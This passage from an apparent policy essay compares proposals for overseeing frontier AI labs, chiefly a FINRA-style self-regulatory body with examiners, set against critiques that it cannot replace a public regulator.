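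Thomas gives the most detailed design. Every developer of a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join a body that writes safety rules, which a government agency would approve. Examiners would audit data selection, training and monitoring after release. Models that a company uses only internally would also have to pass safety tests. The board would have two or three more independent governors than industry governors.

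| | Government resident | Examiner from a FINRA-style body |
|---|---|---|
| Legal hook | License or statute | Compulsory membership under a statute |
| Employer | Public agency | Private nonprofit with a mostly independent board |
| Pay for a top engineer | Civil service scale | About $1 million a year |
| Money comes from | Taxes or fees from the labs | A charge on companies that supply computing |
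| Stop power | Agency orders a halt | Body requires more tests; supervising agency suspends a model |
| Likeliest political pressure | From the president | From companies with seats on the board |

Thomas's design would allow examiners to work inside the labs every day but does not require it. His main argument for a supervised private body is that Congress has repeatedly let such bodies in finance and energy pay high salaries and write rules quickly. He concedes that Congress could in theory give a public agency the same freedom, but says it never has. He also notes that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, but could not remove a private board. That protection might appeal to critics of the White House's influence over the NRC.

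His funding proposal would also make the examiners less dependent on any one lab than direct fees would, because it charges cloud companies, which would pass the charge on to all their customers. Nguyen and colleagues still want all the money for setting safety standards to come from outside the industry, because ratings agencies that relied on fees from the firms they rated lost the public's trust in the 2008 crisis.

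Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, accepts only a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), he draws on the history of finance to argue that they cannot replace public oversight. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, explain that FINRA is hard to copy because it enforces laws that Congress has passed over nearly a century, and the SEC must approve its work. Frontier AI has no comparable federal law or agency. They also cite the advocacy group Better Markets, which finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even under SEC oversight.

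This objection is stronger than the one about who pays, because an examiner from an industry body could be as expert and honest as a public official but would still need a government agency that can act when the body will not. Thomas accepts this and wants Congress to build the agency out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests models and currently sits within a non-regulatory agency. Until Congress acts, he suggests, the president could sponsor a voluntary version, though labs could presumably leave it when they disliked a finding.

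Some in the industry oppose even the FINRA model. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a bad idea. The regulator was still only a proposal in early December.

On November 20, the SEC proposed taking direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a vast record of market activity operated by an organization that FINRA oversees, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. The proposal follows years of complaints about the system's cost and its collection of personal data. Exchanges and brokers would report to the SEC or to whomever it chooses. The SEC can propose this because it ordered the system's creation. The government could also compel a frontier lab to hand over information, for example under the Defense Production Act, as Leicht notes, but it has no comparable running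 record of what AI agents do.
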